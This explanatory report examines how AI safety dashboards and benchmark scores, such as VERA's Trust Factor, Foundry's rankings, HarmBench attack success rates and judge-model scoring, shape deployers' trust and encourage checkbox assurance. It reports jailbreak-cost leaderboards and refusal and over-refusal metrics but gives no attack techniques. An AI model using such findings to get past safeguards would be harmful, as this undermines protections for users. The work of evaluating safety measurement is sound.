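# How AI safety dashboards shape deployers' judgment and encourage checkbox assurance

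## What a safety dashboard is and who decides with it

A safety dashboard is any display that condenses test results about an AI system into scores, grades, colours or ranks for someone deciding whether to use it. It may be a ranked list on a cloud platform, a letter grade from a non-profit, a gauge on an internal web page or a single slide. A full round of the underlying tests can produce thousands of lines of prompts, answers and marks. Few people who approve an AI system read that material, and many could not open it without help.

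*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a year of preparing release decisions at the bank BNP Paribas. An engineer runs the test software, which works only from a command line, and brings a summary slide to the review meeting. The model's owner and business managers, who must approve the deployment, see a table of scores with no link to the tests behind them. In one review, somebody asked which tests had produced a model's score of 0.50 for AI disclosure (roughly, whether the model identifies itself as a machine). The information was already in the files, but finding it meant searching a 209-line log for the ten replies behind the score. Most of the researchers work at the bank, and this is their own observation rather than a measured study. It led them to build VERA, a dashboard that lets reviewers open a score and see what produced it.

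### The terms

A provider builds an AI system, and a deployer uses it under its own authority. When a bank runs Meta's Llama model on its own servers, Meta is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Deployers often get models through a cloud platform, which offers models from many providers in one catalogue. The platform has not necessarily vetted every model it lists. Microsoft states that it has applied its own responsible-AI standards to evaluate the models it sells directly, but has not evaluated the others, including Anthropic's.

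A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes a widely used benchmark of 400 items that test whether a model refuses harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. A model can word a harmful answer in too many ways for an answer key to list, so another language model, called a judge model, decides whether each answer counts as harmful.

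Those marks give the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out. A model that complied with 20 of the 400 requests would have a rate of 5 percent, and lower is better. The word "attack" can mislead, because Microsoft sends the HarmBench requests in its model rankings without trying to trick the model into answering.

Aggregation is the rule that combines many results into one score. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) makes this rule visible in its Systemic Risk Index, which tests each model on several variants of each harmful request. A switch on the dashboard lets the reader choose between the average over all variants and the worst answer to each request. Switching from the average to the worst case lowers the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points out of 100, even though the models and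 their answers are the same.

### The displays in use in late 2026

Cloud platforms put safety rankings where customers choose models. In *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, Liu (2025) announced such a ranking for Microsoft's AI development platform, now called Foundry. Liu named developers, compliance teams and "AI governance stakeholders" as its users and recommended it especially for regulated fields such as healthcare, education and finance. Liu also acknowledged that no single open benchmark can represent the full range of model safety, and that a benchmark can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a model. Microsoft's *Select models using benchmarks*, a training unit for people about to deploy a model, does not mention the limits of the safety benchmarks. It describes benchmarks as "objective, measurable data" and teaches that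 a lower attack success rate means a safer model, though it also suggests that customers run tests on their own data.

Outside the platforms, several organisations publish their own assessments. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched the newest, a safety index, on 1 December 2026 to help "users and decision-makers" choose models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index deliberately leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, because the right response is a matter of judgment for the first two and depends on context for the third. The score therefore doesn't cover bias, the most important risk for an employer choosing a model to sort job applications. The front page of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful behaviour, gives a percentage for each hazard instead of a single verdict. In November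 2026, for example, it listed a 1.4 percent chance that one attempt would break the chemical-weapons safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan also offers press kits with charts and logos, so many readers will see its figures in news stories, one step further from the tests.

Letter grades look the most familiar, but they have no common meaning. The industry consortium MLCommons grades chat models against other models. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* says that a good grade indicates risk no higher than that of a reference group of accessible models, within the hazards tested, and does not mean "risk free". If the whole reference group were dangerous, a dangerous model could still earn a good grade. Emmerson and colleagues grade on a fixed scale, so one model's grade does not depend on the others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies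 instead of models. A panel of seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, including whistleblower protection, military use and some benchmark results.

The ratings of xAI, which makes the Grok models, show how far such verdicts can diverge. On the index that Emmerson and colleagues published in September 2026, xAI came third of nine developers, with a C+. In July, the Future of Life Institute had ranked the same nine companies and placed xAI seventh, with an F. That same month, the research non-profit FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to find a reliable jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 was the weakest of four models, with a jailbreak cost of $58. FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak for the two strongest models and put the likely cost of finding one above $14,000.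 These results do not contradict one another, because the first measures answers to a set of harmful requests, the second a company's conduct, and the third the cost of a jailbreak. But if a manager sees only one of them, their view of whether xAI is "safe" will depend heavily on which one it is.

Deployers also have their own displays, including VERA. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes another, built for testing mental-health chatbots, that was shown to clinicians, engineers, policy experts and red teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults). Fairness toolkits, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and the open-source Fairlearn, are software for measuring and reducing unequal treatment between groups. They suit data scientists, who can write code, though managers may also see their charts. The model card, the plainest format, is a short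 document in which a developer states a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Quériaux and colleagues point out that people usually write these cards by hand, so nothing links a figure on the card to a particular test run.

| Kind of display | Example | What the reader sees | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking on a cloud platform | Microsoft Foundry | Models in order of attack success rate, beside quality, cost and speed | Developers, compliance and governance staff |
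| Independent index | Artificial Analysis; Future of Life Institute | One score per model; one grade per company | People choosing models; specialists and the public |
| Public tracker or leaderboard | Gray Swan; FAR.AI | Failure rate per hazard; cost of a jailbreak in dollars | Press, public, policymakers |
| Internal review dashboard | VERA | A gauge with colour bands, then a table of requirements | Staff who review a deployment |
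| Fairness toolkit | AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn | Differences in results between groups | Data scientists |
| Model card | A developer's page for one model | A form with uses, results and limits | Anyone considering the model |

### Those who test and those who approve

At BNP Paribas, engineers run the tests, and the model's owner and business managers approve the deployment. Compliance or risk-management staff, whom banks call the second line of defence, supervise the process. The engineer knows which tests failed to run properly and which risks nobody tested. The managers, not the engineer, are accountable for the deployment, but they learn of these gaps only if the engineer puts them on the slide or somebody asks.

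Dashboards separated designers from users long before anyone used them for AI safety. In *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI*, Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe how experts usually design a dashboard and then hand it over to its users. Software vendors promised that no-code tools would end users' dependence on experts, but earlier research reviewed in the paper found that the dependence remained. The distance is greater with a public index. Artificial Analysis does not know that a particular hospital is reading its chart or what the hospital wants the model for, and it takes no part in the hospital's decision.

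It is less clear how often a safety score settles a deployment decision than vendors' announcements suggest. *More than Marketing* (2024), an interview study of people who work with AI benchmarks, recorded 18 instances of using benchmarks to compare models and only 3 of using them to decide whether to use a model for a particular purpose. The interviews predate the safety rankings on Foundry, and habits may have changed since. Comparing models can also include deciding against some of them. A team that shortlists the three best-ranked models has already rejected the rest, though it may never call that a deployment decision.

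### What would count as a good decision

Safety dashboards may give non-specialists more confidence than the evidence supports. To test this, a researcher could give comparable groups of deployers the same candidate systems. One group would see only the dashboard's summary, and another would see the underlying results or a summary with its gaps marked. Everyone would decide whether to deploy each system and estimate how likely it was to run for a year without serious harm. The researcher would then compare those estimates with how the systems behaved.

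Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they turn out to be right. Suppose a manager approves ten systems and gives each a 90 percent chance of a year without serious harm. If about nine get through the year, the manager is well calibrated. If only six do, the manager has false confidence, because the estimate was 30 percentage points too high. Too little confidence is also a problem, since a manager who trusts nothing will reject useful systems. If readers of the summary were as well calibrated as readers of the full results, the worry about false confidence would be wrong, at least for those readers and those systems.

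Such a study is hard to run in a real organisation because serious incidents are rare and nobody finds out whether a rejected system would have caused harm. Researchers can avoid both problems by running a somewhat less realistic experiment on systems with known faults, but most measure something easier instead.

A study can separately measure whether readers extract the right facts, how much they come to trust the system, what they choose, and whether the choice turns out well. For example, a manager at a lender that wants a chatbot to talk to loan applicants may see an attack success rate of 2 percent. The manager may correctly understand that the model carried out two in every hundred harmful test requests and still trust the chatbot too much, because equal treatment of applicants lies outside the seven categories of harm in HarmBench. Or the manager may distrust the number and approve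 the chatbot anyway because the launch date is fixed. A careless approval may also turn out well by luck, so one good result is weak evidence that the decision was sound.

Success on one of these outcomes therefore does not establish the next. Quériaux and colleagues tested how accurately people read VERA's results, which they call a proxy for reading ability, not for the quality of decisions. None of the four model evaluations they report was used in a real release decision. Their study also shows that users' opinions can be a poor guide to their performance. Participants rated the ease of launching a test run 4.11 out of 5 on average, yet only five of the nine who tried managed to launch one. Emmerson and colleagues collected only opinions. They asked 21 people to explore the dashboard freely and then rate their own understanding, which measures how clear the display feels. In the mental-health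 study, a sceptical red teamer became more trusting after hearing how the researchers had validated their method, and participants agreed that the dashboard should display its own validation. Validation is a sensible reason to trust the dashboard more, but that trust does not establish that a clinic would place its patients better, which participants saw as one use of the tool ("knowing who to put where").

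Another failure is checkbox assurance, which means treating the existence of a score, report or certificate as proof of safety without examining what it shows. NVIDIA's *RIVA Punctuation* page, a model card for software that adds punctuation to text, has one field for measures taken against unwanted bias and another for the role of adversely affected groups in design and testing. Both are filled in with "None". That may be honest, and tolerable for a punctuation tool, but a reviewer whose checklist requires only a model card with a completed bias section would tick the box.

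An accurate score with a clear warning can be used the same way. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, which it suggested governments could require in public purchasing. FAR.AI says in the same announcement that meeting the standard does not certify a model as secure, because the standard covers known attacks that other developers already defend against. A purchasing officer can apply the requirement correctly, record the result as "security verified", and never learn which attacks the standard leaves out.

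## How test results become one score

Producing a safety score takes six steps. An evaluator chooses the prompts, collects the model's answers, has a judge mark them, averages the marks, decides how much each average should count, and turns the total into a colour or a grade. Each step discards information, and a deployer who sees only the result cannot recover it.

### What each step discards

The choice of prompts determines a score's coverage, meaning which of the relevant risks the tests examine. A risk outside the tests has no effect on the score. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that responsible-AI benchmarking is growing but still not keeping up with deployment. A lack of computing power can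 narrow coverage further, as it did for VERA, the BNP Paribas dashboard. VERA can score 12 of the 18 requirements in the framework it follows, an unofficial technical reading of the EU AI Act, but Quériaux and colleagues could run their four models on only five of those 12.

Many tests send each prompt once and keep one answer. Models do not always answer the same way, so a model that gives dangerous instructions one time in ten will usually pass. MLCommons lists this variation among the causes of "substantial uncertainty" in its grades, and adds that its artificial single prompts don't test sustained conversations. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 proprietary models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks spread over several turns, and the two methods ranked the models differently. Both work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so gains if customers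 distrust single-prompt tests.

The judge model reduces each answer, which may be several paragraphs long, to a label that is often just "harmful" or "safe". *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) points out that a record of "refused" or "answered" cannot distinguish a safe model from one that was over-cautious, incapable or confused about the instruction. Good overall agreement can also hide a judge's worst mistakes, because when risky answers are rare, a judge that calls everything safe will be right most of the time. In Reynolds' pilot of 54 answers, a judge model agreed with Reynolds' own labels 67 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the kind of label, yet missed every answer Reynolds had marked as risky. The pilot is far too small to give a general error rate, and only one person wrote the labels.

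Averaging lets a strong result cancel a weak one. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found an average score of 95.7 percent on misinformation and 24.3 percent on privacy and impersonation. The plain mean is 60 percent, which hides the weak result. An average over prompts also treats every prompt as equally serious, so the number of prompts on a subject becomes a hidden weight. HarmBench has 100 requests about copyright, 56 about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and 25 about harassment, according to *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026). In a plain average over the benchmark, reproducing a protected text counts as much as helping to make a nerve agent, and copyright as a whole counts almost twice as much as the chemical and biological category.

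Explicit weights are easier to dispute, and they can determine which model ranks first. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark for national-security and public-safety risks, gives each model a risk score for its answers to harmful requests and an over-refusal score for turning down harmless ones, with lower scores being better on both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, scored 14.1 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, while OpenAI's o1 scored 21.7 and 5.2. Subtracting each score from 100 and averaging the two results puts o1 ahead, 86.6 to 82.1. Giving risk three times the weight of over-refusal puts Claude ahead, 84.0 to 82.4. Neither weighting is wrong, because a deployer running a helpline for teenagers could reasonably choose different weights from one running a laboratory's research assistant.

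Converting scores to letter grades then hides differences within a band and exaggerates differences at its edge. On the Systemic Risk Index from Emmerson and colleagues, Anthropic's 73.3 for cyber offence and OpenAI's 67.9 both earn a B, despite the 5.4-point gap. Anthropic's overall score of 73.5 earns a B+, although it is only 0.2 points above its cyber offence score.

### VERA's Trust Factor by hand

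VERA's main gauge, the Trust Factor, is simple enough to check with a calculator. It is a weighted mean of four scores between 0 and 1, multiplied by 100. Cyber resilience has a weight of 0.35, toxicity 0.25, privacy 0.20 and robustness 0.20. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the sum is:

0.35 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.750 + 0.20 × 0.728 + 0.20 × 1.000 = 0.664

The gauge therefore shows 66.4, in the orange band between 40 and 70.

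Two of the four scores give no information about Llama. VERA's privacy test scans 230 invented bank documents and never queries the model, so every model gets 0.728. The proper robustness test needs data that the bank's set-up does not expose, so VERA substitutes a simpler check, which gave all four models a perfect 1.000. Together, these two scores add 34.6 points to every model's total (100 × (0.20 × 0.728 + 0.20 × 1.000)), which is more than half of Llama's total.

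Without the other terms, the score is the sum of the cyber and toxicity terms divided by their combined weight of 0.60. For Llama, this is (0.35 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.750) / 0.60 = 0.531, or 53.1.

| Model | Cyber resilience | Toxicity | Trust Factor | Without the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.500 | 0.596 | 67.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.375 | 0.750 | 66.4 | 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.375 | 0.750 | 66.4 | 53.1 |
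| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.250 | 0.625 | 58.9 | 40.6 |

The models stay in the same order because the constants add the same amount to each score, but the gap between best and worst grows from 8.1 points to 13.4. Qwen, which had been well inside the orange band, ends up less than a point above the lowest band. Under the original formula, a model that scored zero on both cyber resilience and toxicity would still get 34.6, only 5.4 points short of orange.

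Mistral has the worst toxicity score of the four models but the highest total, because cyber resilience carries more weight. If cyber resilience and toxicity each have a weight of 0.30, Llama and Gemma overtake it, by 68.3 to 67.4. If the two original weights are swapped, Llama and Gemma reach 70.2 and enter the green band. A bank that runs a public chatbot might well prefer the swapped weights because toxicity matters more to it. It would then see two green models, while a bank using VERA's default weights would see none.

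VERA also loses detail in the scores below its gauge. It reduces each benchmark to a pass or a fail, so a narrow pass counts the same as a comfortable one. Its capability score of 0.800 for Llama, for example, means that the model passed four of five benchmarks.

Quériaux and colleagues call the Trust Factor a navigational summary rather than a verdict, describe the colour thresholds as policy choices, and flag the substitute robustness check in the table beneath the gauge. They also let each organisation change the weights, and they record the weights with each run, but the gauge itself shows neither the weights nor these caveats.

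### Misleading labels and unequal tests

A score's name can mislead even when the score is calculated correctly. As of April 2026, Microsoft's documentation for Foundry interprets a low attack success rate as "better robustness against attacks designed to elicit standard harmful content", although the test involves no attacks. Microsoft also turns off Foundry's guardrails for the test, which normally filter a model's inputs and outputs.

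Testing without attacks makes a model look safer than it would be against a determined user, but testing without guardrails makes it look riskier than the filtered product a customer might run. Which effect is larger depends on the model, the filters and the users, so a deployer can't correct the rate by adding or subtracting a few points.

Tests that share a benchmark name can also work differently. The original HarmBench evaluation wraps each request in 16 attack methods, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes, while the lab's own page reports results from direct requests. The lab also marks HarmBench as saturated, meaning it no longer separates models well. On a test of 400 requests, each answer moves the rate by 0.25 percentage points, so a few borderline answers can reorder models that cluster near zero. Gray Swan measures how often jailbreaks succeed, in one turn or several, so a rate of 2 percent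 on its tracker indicates much stronger resistance than 2 percent on Foundry.

Foundry's other safety rankings follow different rules. One uses WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons, so a higher score is worse. Microsoft leaves the guardrails on for this test, though they do not target the subjects it covers. Another ranking uses ToxiGen, which measures how well a model recognises hate speech, so a higher score is better. This ability is useful for content moderation, but it does not show that the model will refuse to write hate speech.

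The Artificial Analysis Safety Index covers less than its name suggests. Artificial Analysis combines four public tests, including versions of FORTRESS and CyberSecEval, with one of its own that checks whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques. It merges the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to refusals. A model that refused everything would come first if the index left out the harmless requests. Including them makes the ranking depend partly on how much extra weight refusals get, as it did for Claude and o1.

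Artificial Analysis published the index with a taxonomy of five risk areas for businesses: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. The index tests only parts of cybersecurity and content. Within those two areas, it leaves out non-consensual sexual imagery and malicious tool calls, in which a model misuses the software it has access to. Malicious tool calls may be a main worry for a company that wants an AI agent to handle customer accounts. The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. That is a defensible place to start, but it is narrow for something called a safety index.

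Artificial Analysis also tests open and proprietary models under different conditions. It reaches proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters the developers run there. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. This difference makes sense because the aim is to imitate a motivated attacker, who could download an open model and leave the filters out. But if a hospital plans to run an open model behind its own filter, the index doesn't measure the system its patients would use, and the comparison with a proprietary model may be unfair to the open one.

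### Average, worst case and capability

The average and worst-case scores on the Systemic Risk Index both come from altered versions of existing test items. Emmerson and colleagues took 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks on weapons, cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control. They reworded each item, changed its tone, reframed it, asked the model to reconsider its answer, and placed the request in a simulated workplace with documents and a conversation history. The original wording does not count towards the score, because it may have appeared in the models' training data.

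Under the average rule, a model's score is the mean of two averages, one from the altered requests and one from the simulated workplaces. Under the worst-case rule, the score is the average of each item's lowest mark across all its versions, including both altered requests and simulated workplaces. A model that refuses a request in four versions and complies in the fifth gets partial credit for that request under the average rule but none under the worst-case rule.

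Switching from the average to the worst case lowers every model's score, but it also separates models with similar averages. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Flash all average between 72.3 and 72.5. In the worst case, Gemma scores 50.3, Qwen 49.3 and Llama only 35.8. Llama's refusals evidently depend much more on how a request is phrased. This matters to anyone who opens a chatbot to the public, because users will phrase their requests in many different ways.

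The worst-case score can make a model look less safe than it is, though, because it keeps errors that lower the score. If a judge wrongly marks one safe answer as harmful, that mark counts, whereas a mistake in the model's favour disappears as soon as another version scores lower. Altering a request can also change what it tests. A human reviewer who compared 96 altered items with the originals found that 83 percent preserved the harm, but only two-thirds did for manipulation. The judge models agreed with human graders about as well as two humans agreed with each other, so large judging errors are probably uncommon. Still, some of the drop in score comes from the measurement rather than the model, and adding more versions of each request could lower the worst-case score but never raise it.

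The dashboard also has a slider for capability, on the reasoning that a model's potential for harm depends on what it can do as well as on how it behaves. The formula is:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's capability out of 100, and w is the position of the slider between 0 and 1. Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60, and a second has a safety score of 70 and a capability of 20. At w = 0, only the safety score counts, and the first model leads 80 to 70. At w = 0.5, the formula takes the square root of the product of s and 100 − c, so the first model gets √(80 × 40) = 56.6 and the second gets √(70 × 80) = 74.8. At w = 1, the safety score no longer counts, and the least capable model scores highest.

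The value of c comes from Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which also changes. *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* records version 4.2 on 4 September 2026 and version 4.3 three days later, with one test replaced and another upgraded. Such a revision can change a model's adjusted safety score even if the model's answers stay the same. VERA's designers left capability out of their gauge, arguing that greater capability does not in itself make a model safer. Both approaches are reasonable, but they would rank the same models differently.

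### The same answers under different judges

So far the marks themselves have stayed fixed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested how much marks depend on the judge. They took five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from major AI providers' usage policies, and split each into its prompts and its scorer, which includes the judge model, its instructions and the scale. They used every scorer to mark 13 open models' answers to every set of prompts, which gave 25 combinations of prompts and scorer. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked that answer.

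The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's scorer marked 97 percent of the answers to its own prompts as unsafe. For the same answers, StrongREJECT's scorer gave about 45 percent, HarmEval's 35, HEx-PHI's 29 and JailbreakBench's 12. The scorers applied different standards, with ForbiddenQuestions' treating almost anything that resembled an answer as unsafe and JailbreakBench's requiring specific harmful details. They disagreed most over borderline answers, such as an explanation of how data breaches expose private information that gave no steps for causing one. A privacy trainer would want that explanation. Whether it counts as unsafe depends on who is asking and why, and none of the scorers had that information.

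Across the whole grid, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The typical spread (median standard deviation) was 15.5 points across scorers and 9.9 across prompts. The difference appeared in only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. Still, a deployer comparing two published scores should ask which scorer and prompts produced each one, because most summaries leave out both.

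Zhang's study also kept the judge model fixed, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and changed only its instructions. Zhang collected six models' answers to the 400 HarmBench requests and wrote 12 sets of instructions for judging them, all with the same definition of harm. The instructions varied in whether the judge was to assess an answer claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether it was given an expert persona. Zhang worded each of the four combinations in three ways.

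The judge called between 13.3 and 37.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on how its prompt was written. With the structure and persona unchanged, rephrasing the prompt in ways a careful reader would take as equivalent moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. One wording addressed the judge as a "senior AI safety evaluator" and another as a "seasoned content safety specialist", and the set of prompts with the second phrase consistently produced more verdicts of harmful. GPT-4.1's rate, by contrast, moved by only 2.1 points.

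The breakdown by subject makes the result less alarming for some uses. The harmful rate for copyright requests moved by 39.6 points, and because copyright makes up a quarter of the benchmark, that is enough to shift the overall rate by about ten points. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, and chemical and biological requests moved by 4.3. Much of the instability therefore comes from disagreement over how closely an answer may follow a protected text. Foundry ranks copyright separately, which keeps the problem out of its other rankings. But when Microsoft announced the rankings, it said that it also combines the rates across the groups as a stand-in for model safety, and a combined figure would have the same problem.

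Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with the judge's, so the study doesn't establish which wording is right. An organisation also can't count on fixing the problem by writing its own definition of harm. Reynolds cites an experiment by Alloula and colleagues (2026) in which judge models received altered definitions of safety. Following those definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15 percent of the verdicts, but the judges changed 5 percent on average, so they largely kept to the idea of safety they had learned in training.

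### Whether the score measures safety

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues questioned the construct validity of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. According to Khan and Hadfield-Menell's summary, scores on many of these benchmarks rose and fell with general capability, so "safety" on those tests might not be separable from overall quality. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

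The tests may still be useful despite the correlation. A better model may identify harmful requests more often, and refusing them for that reason is a real improvement. But Foundry shows safety beside quality, as if they were separate reasons to choose a model. If the safety ranking mostly repeats the quality ranking, a deployer who relies on both is largely counting the same reason twice.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a later study by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models using statistical methods from educational testing. It found three separate factors, including how strictly a model refuses and how truthful it is. A model can be strong on one and weak on another, which an overall score hides. The study also found that benchmarks duplicate one another, so an index that averages two tests of strict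 refusal and one of truthfulness gives refusal twice the weight of truthfulness.

When small models are tested, incompetence can be scored as partial safety. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 small models of the kind that run on phones and other devices, scoring safe answers 1, harmful answers 0, and ambiguous or irrelevant answers 0.5. A model that produced only gibberish would score 0.5. So would a model that refused half of the harmful requests and gave full instructions for the other half, but a manager would be unwise to treat the two alike.

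On HarmBench, with GPT-4o as the judge, 55 percent of the answers from 16 of the models were ambiguous. Shaik and colleagues recalculated the ranking, counting the ambiguous answers as harmful, safe or something in between, or leaving them out. Depending on the method, a model's rank varied by an average of more than seven places out of 16. On a set of short, obviously dangerous prompts, only 6 percent of answers were ambiguous and ranks varied by an average of less than one place. Large models produced far fewer ambiguous answers, so the problem mainly affects organisations that choose a small model for its cost or privacy.

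### Comparisons that survive a change of method

The models ranked safest and least safe tend to keep their places when the method changes. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, Google's Gemma 2 was among the three safest models under every combination they ranked, and two models deliberately modified to remove their refusals stayed among the four least safe. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 of Zhang's wordings. On the Systemic Risk Index, the two Claude models lead and the two Mistral models come last under both the average and the worst-case rule.

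MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 both have such low rates that it is uncertain which ranks as safer, although Zhang describes MiniMax M2 as reliably the safest of the six models. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the requests, the order of these two models changed with the wording in about half of the samples. This hardly matters to a deployer, since the two would do about equally well on this test.

The middle of the ranking matters more than the ends and is less stable. Few organisations need a dashboard to choose between Gemma and a model stripped of its refusals, because that choice is easy with any benchmark. A bank or a clinic might instead be shortlisting models adapted for finance or medicine, and the three least stable models in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study were of this kind. One finance model moved across nine of the 13 places, depending on the prompts and scorer. Another finance model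 and Meditron3, a medical model, each moved across six.

How well benchmarks agree also depends on the kind of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how different benchmarks ranked the models on the same harm, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings match exactly. The correlation averaged 0.84 for fraud, 0.85 for adult content, and about 0.8 for physical and economic harm. It was 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning, and 0.29 for privacy. A claim that one model is safer than another on fraud therefore has a fair chance of holding on another benchmark, but a similar claim about privacy doesn't, even though both benchmarks call the category "privacy".

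A stricter check weakens even the good results. If a benchmark measures fraud, its fraud ranking should correlate more with other benchmarks' fraud rankings than with its own rankings for other harms. Privacy rankings fail this check badly, correlating at 0.29 across benchmarks and 0.69 with the same benchmark's rankings for other harms. Fraud rankings pass narrowly, at 0.84 and 0.81. That margin is so small that the fraud ranking may mostly reflect how readily models refuse in general. The models stripped of their refusals probably also raise all the correlations, because they always rank near the bottom. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this part of their analysis as exploratory.

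A ranking that holds under every wording still doesn't show whether a model meets a fixed limit. DeepSeek V3 ranked last among Zhang's six models under all 12 wordings, but its harmful rate varied. If a company barred models with a harmful rate above 20 percent, DeepSeek would have passed under three wordings and failed under nine.

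## What readers learn from a dashboard and what they miss

The VERA study tested whether people could find facts on its dashboard, and the Systemic Risk Index study asked people how well they understood its dashboard. Both suggest that a dashboard makes a score easier to read but leaves the score's limits hard to see. Most of the evidence on whether readers then trust a system more, or choose a different one, comes from experiments with accuracy figures, trust labels and warnings, not safety scores.

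### Finding facts on VERA

Quériaux and colleagues gave bank staff a finished evaluation of one model, Mistral 7B. Each participant answered six factual questions from the raw result files and then six matching questions from the dashboard. They could find every answer in either format. The software timed them but didn't tell them whether they were right.

The ten people who finished answered a combined 27 of 60 questions correctly from the files (45 percent) and 42 of 60 from the dashboard (70 percent). Seven scored higher with the dashboard, three scored the same, and nobody scored lower. If the format made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about 1.6 percent of the time (p = 0.016).

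| What the question asked for | Correct from the raw files | Correct on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| How weak a requirement is compared with the others | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| A requirement's score and its margin of error | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Which tests lie behind a score | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| How many tests the software ran | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| How many results fall in each colour band | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
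| One of the model's actual answers | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Thirteen of the 15 additional correct answers came from the questions on colour bands and weak requirements. VERA sorts the scores and assigns them to bands, while participants using the raw files had to do that themselves. The thresholds for the bands are policy choices, so a reader who correctly counts the green results has learned how VERA classifies the model. How much that tells them about the model depends on how informative the classification is.

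Seven of the ten participants gave the right number of tests from the raw files, but only three did with the dashboard. The raw log lists the tests line by line, while VERA groups them under requirements. A reviewer who can't tell which tests the software ran can't tell which it left out. But with so few participants, the drop could easily be chance (p = 0.289), and only the colour-band result remains significant after a correction for comparing six questions. Practice can't explain the drop, because everyone used the dashboard second. A harder set of questions might, since eight of the ten participants answered the same set from the files and the other set on the dashboard.

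The fixed order probably helped the dashboard on the other questions, because people had already practised on the files. Each dashboard question also linked to the view that held the answer, whereas a reviewer at work has to decide what to look for. But the raw files had only 119 lines, and the thousands that a full evaluation produces would be harder to search.

The larger problem is that nine of the ten participants were AI researchers, not the compliance and risk staff for whom the bank built VERA. The tenth answered one of six questions correctly in each format but gave up on seven of the 12, so little can be inferred about other non-specialists. Four more people dropped out while working with the raw files, so those who remained may have been unusually willing to read them. Nobody in the study made a deployment decision, also limiting what it can show about deployers' judgment.

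The typical time per question fell from 56 seconds to 30, though this difference could also be chance (p = 0.064). The two people who had done best with the files were no more accurate with the dashboard but took roughly half as long. One of the two who had answered nothing correctly with the files got two answers right with the dashboard but took longer. A dashboard may therefore save experts time and improve accuracy for weaker readers, but ten people are too few to establish that.

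Most mistakes on the dashboard came from failing to find a value, not from misinterpreting it. In one of the bank's internal reviews, however, a reviewer read a score accurately but was wrong about what it measured. The reviewer took a substitute test's score for the real measurement because the dashboard did not yet flag substitutes. This one incident doesn't show how often such errors occur.

### What readers say they understand

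Emmerson and colleagues recruited their 21 participants by convenience, so the group does not represent any wider population. After exploring the Systemic Risk Index, participants rated 13 statements from 1 to 5. Twenty agreed (a rating of 4 or 5) that they understood what the score represents, but only 10 agreed that they understood what it does not represent. Twelve agreed that they could tell a missing measurement from a poor result, and 12 agreed that the dashboard made clear that one score is not enough to call an organisation safe.

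Nobody checked whether the 20 were right about what the score represents. The figure of 10 is also hard to interpret, because someone who admits not knowing what a score leaves out may be better calibrated than someone who wrongly claims to know. Fifteen participants said they could easily find a score's sources, methods and limitations, so at least five felt able to find the limitations but did not feel they understood what the score excludes. Making the information available may therefore not be enough for readers to understand what a score leaves out.

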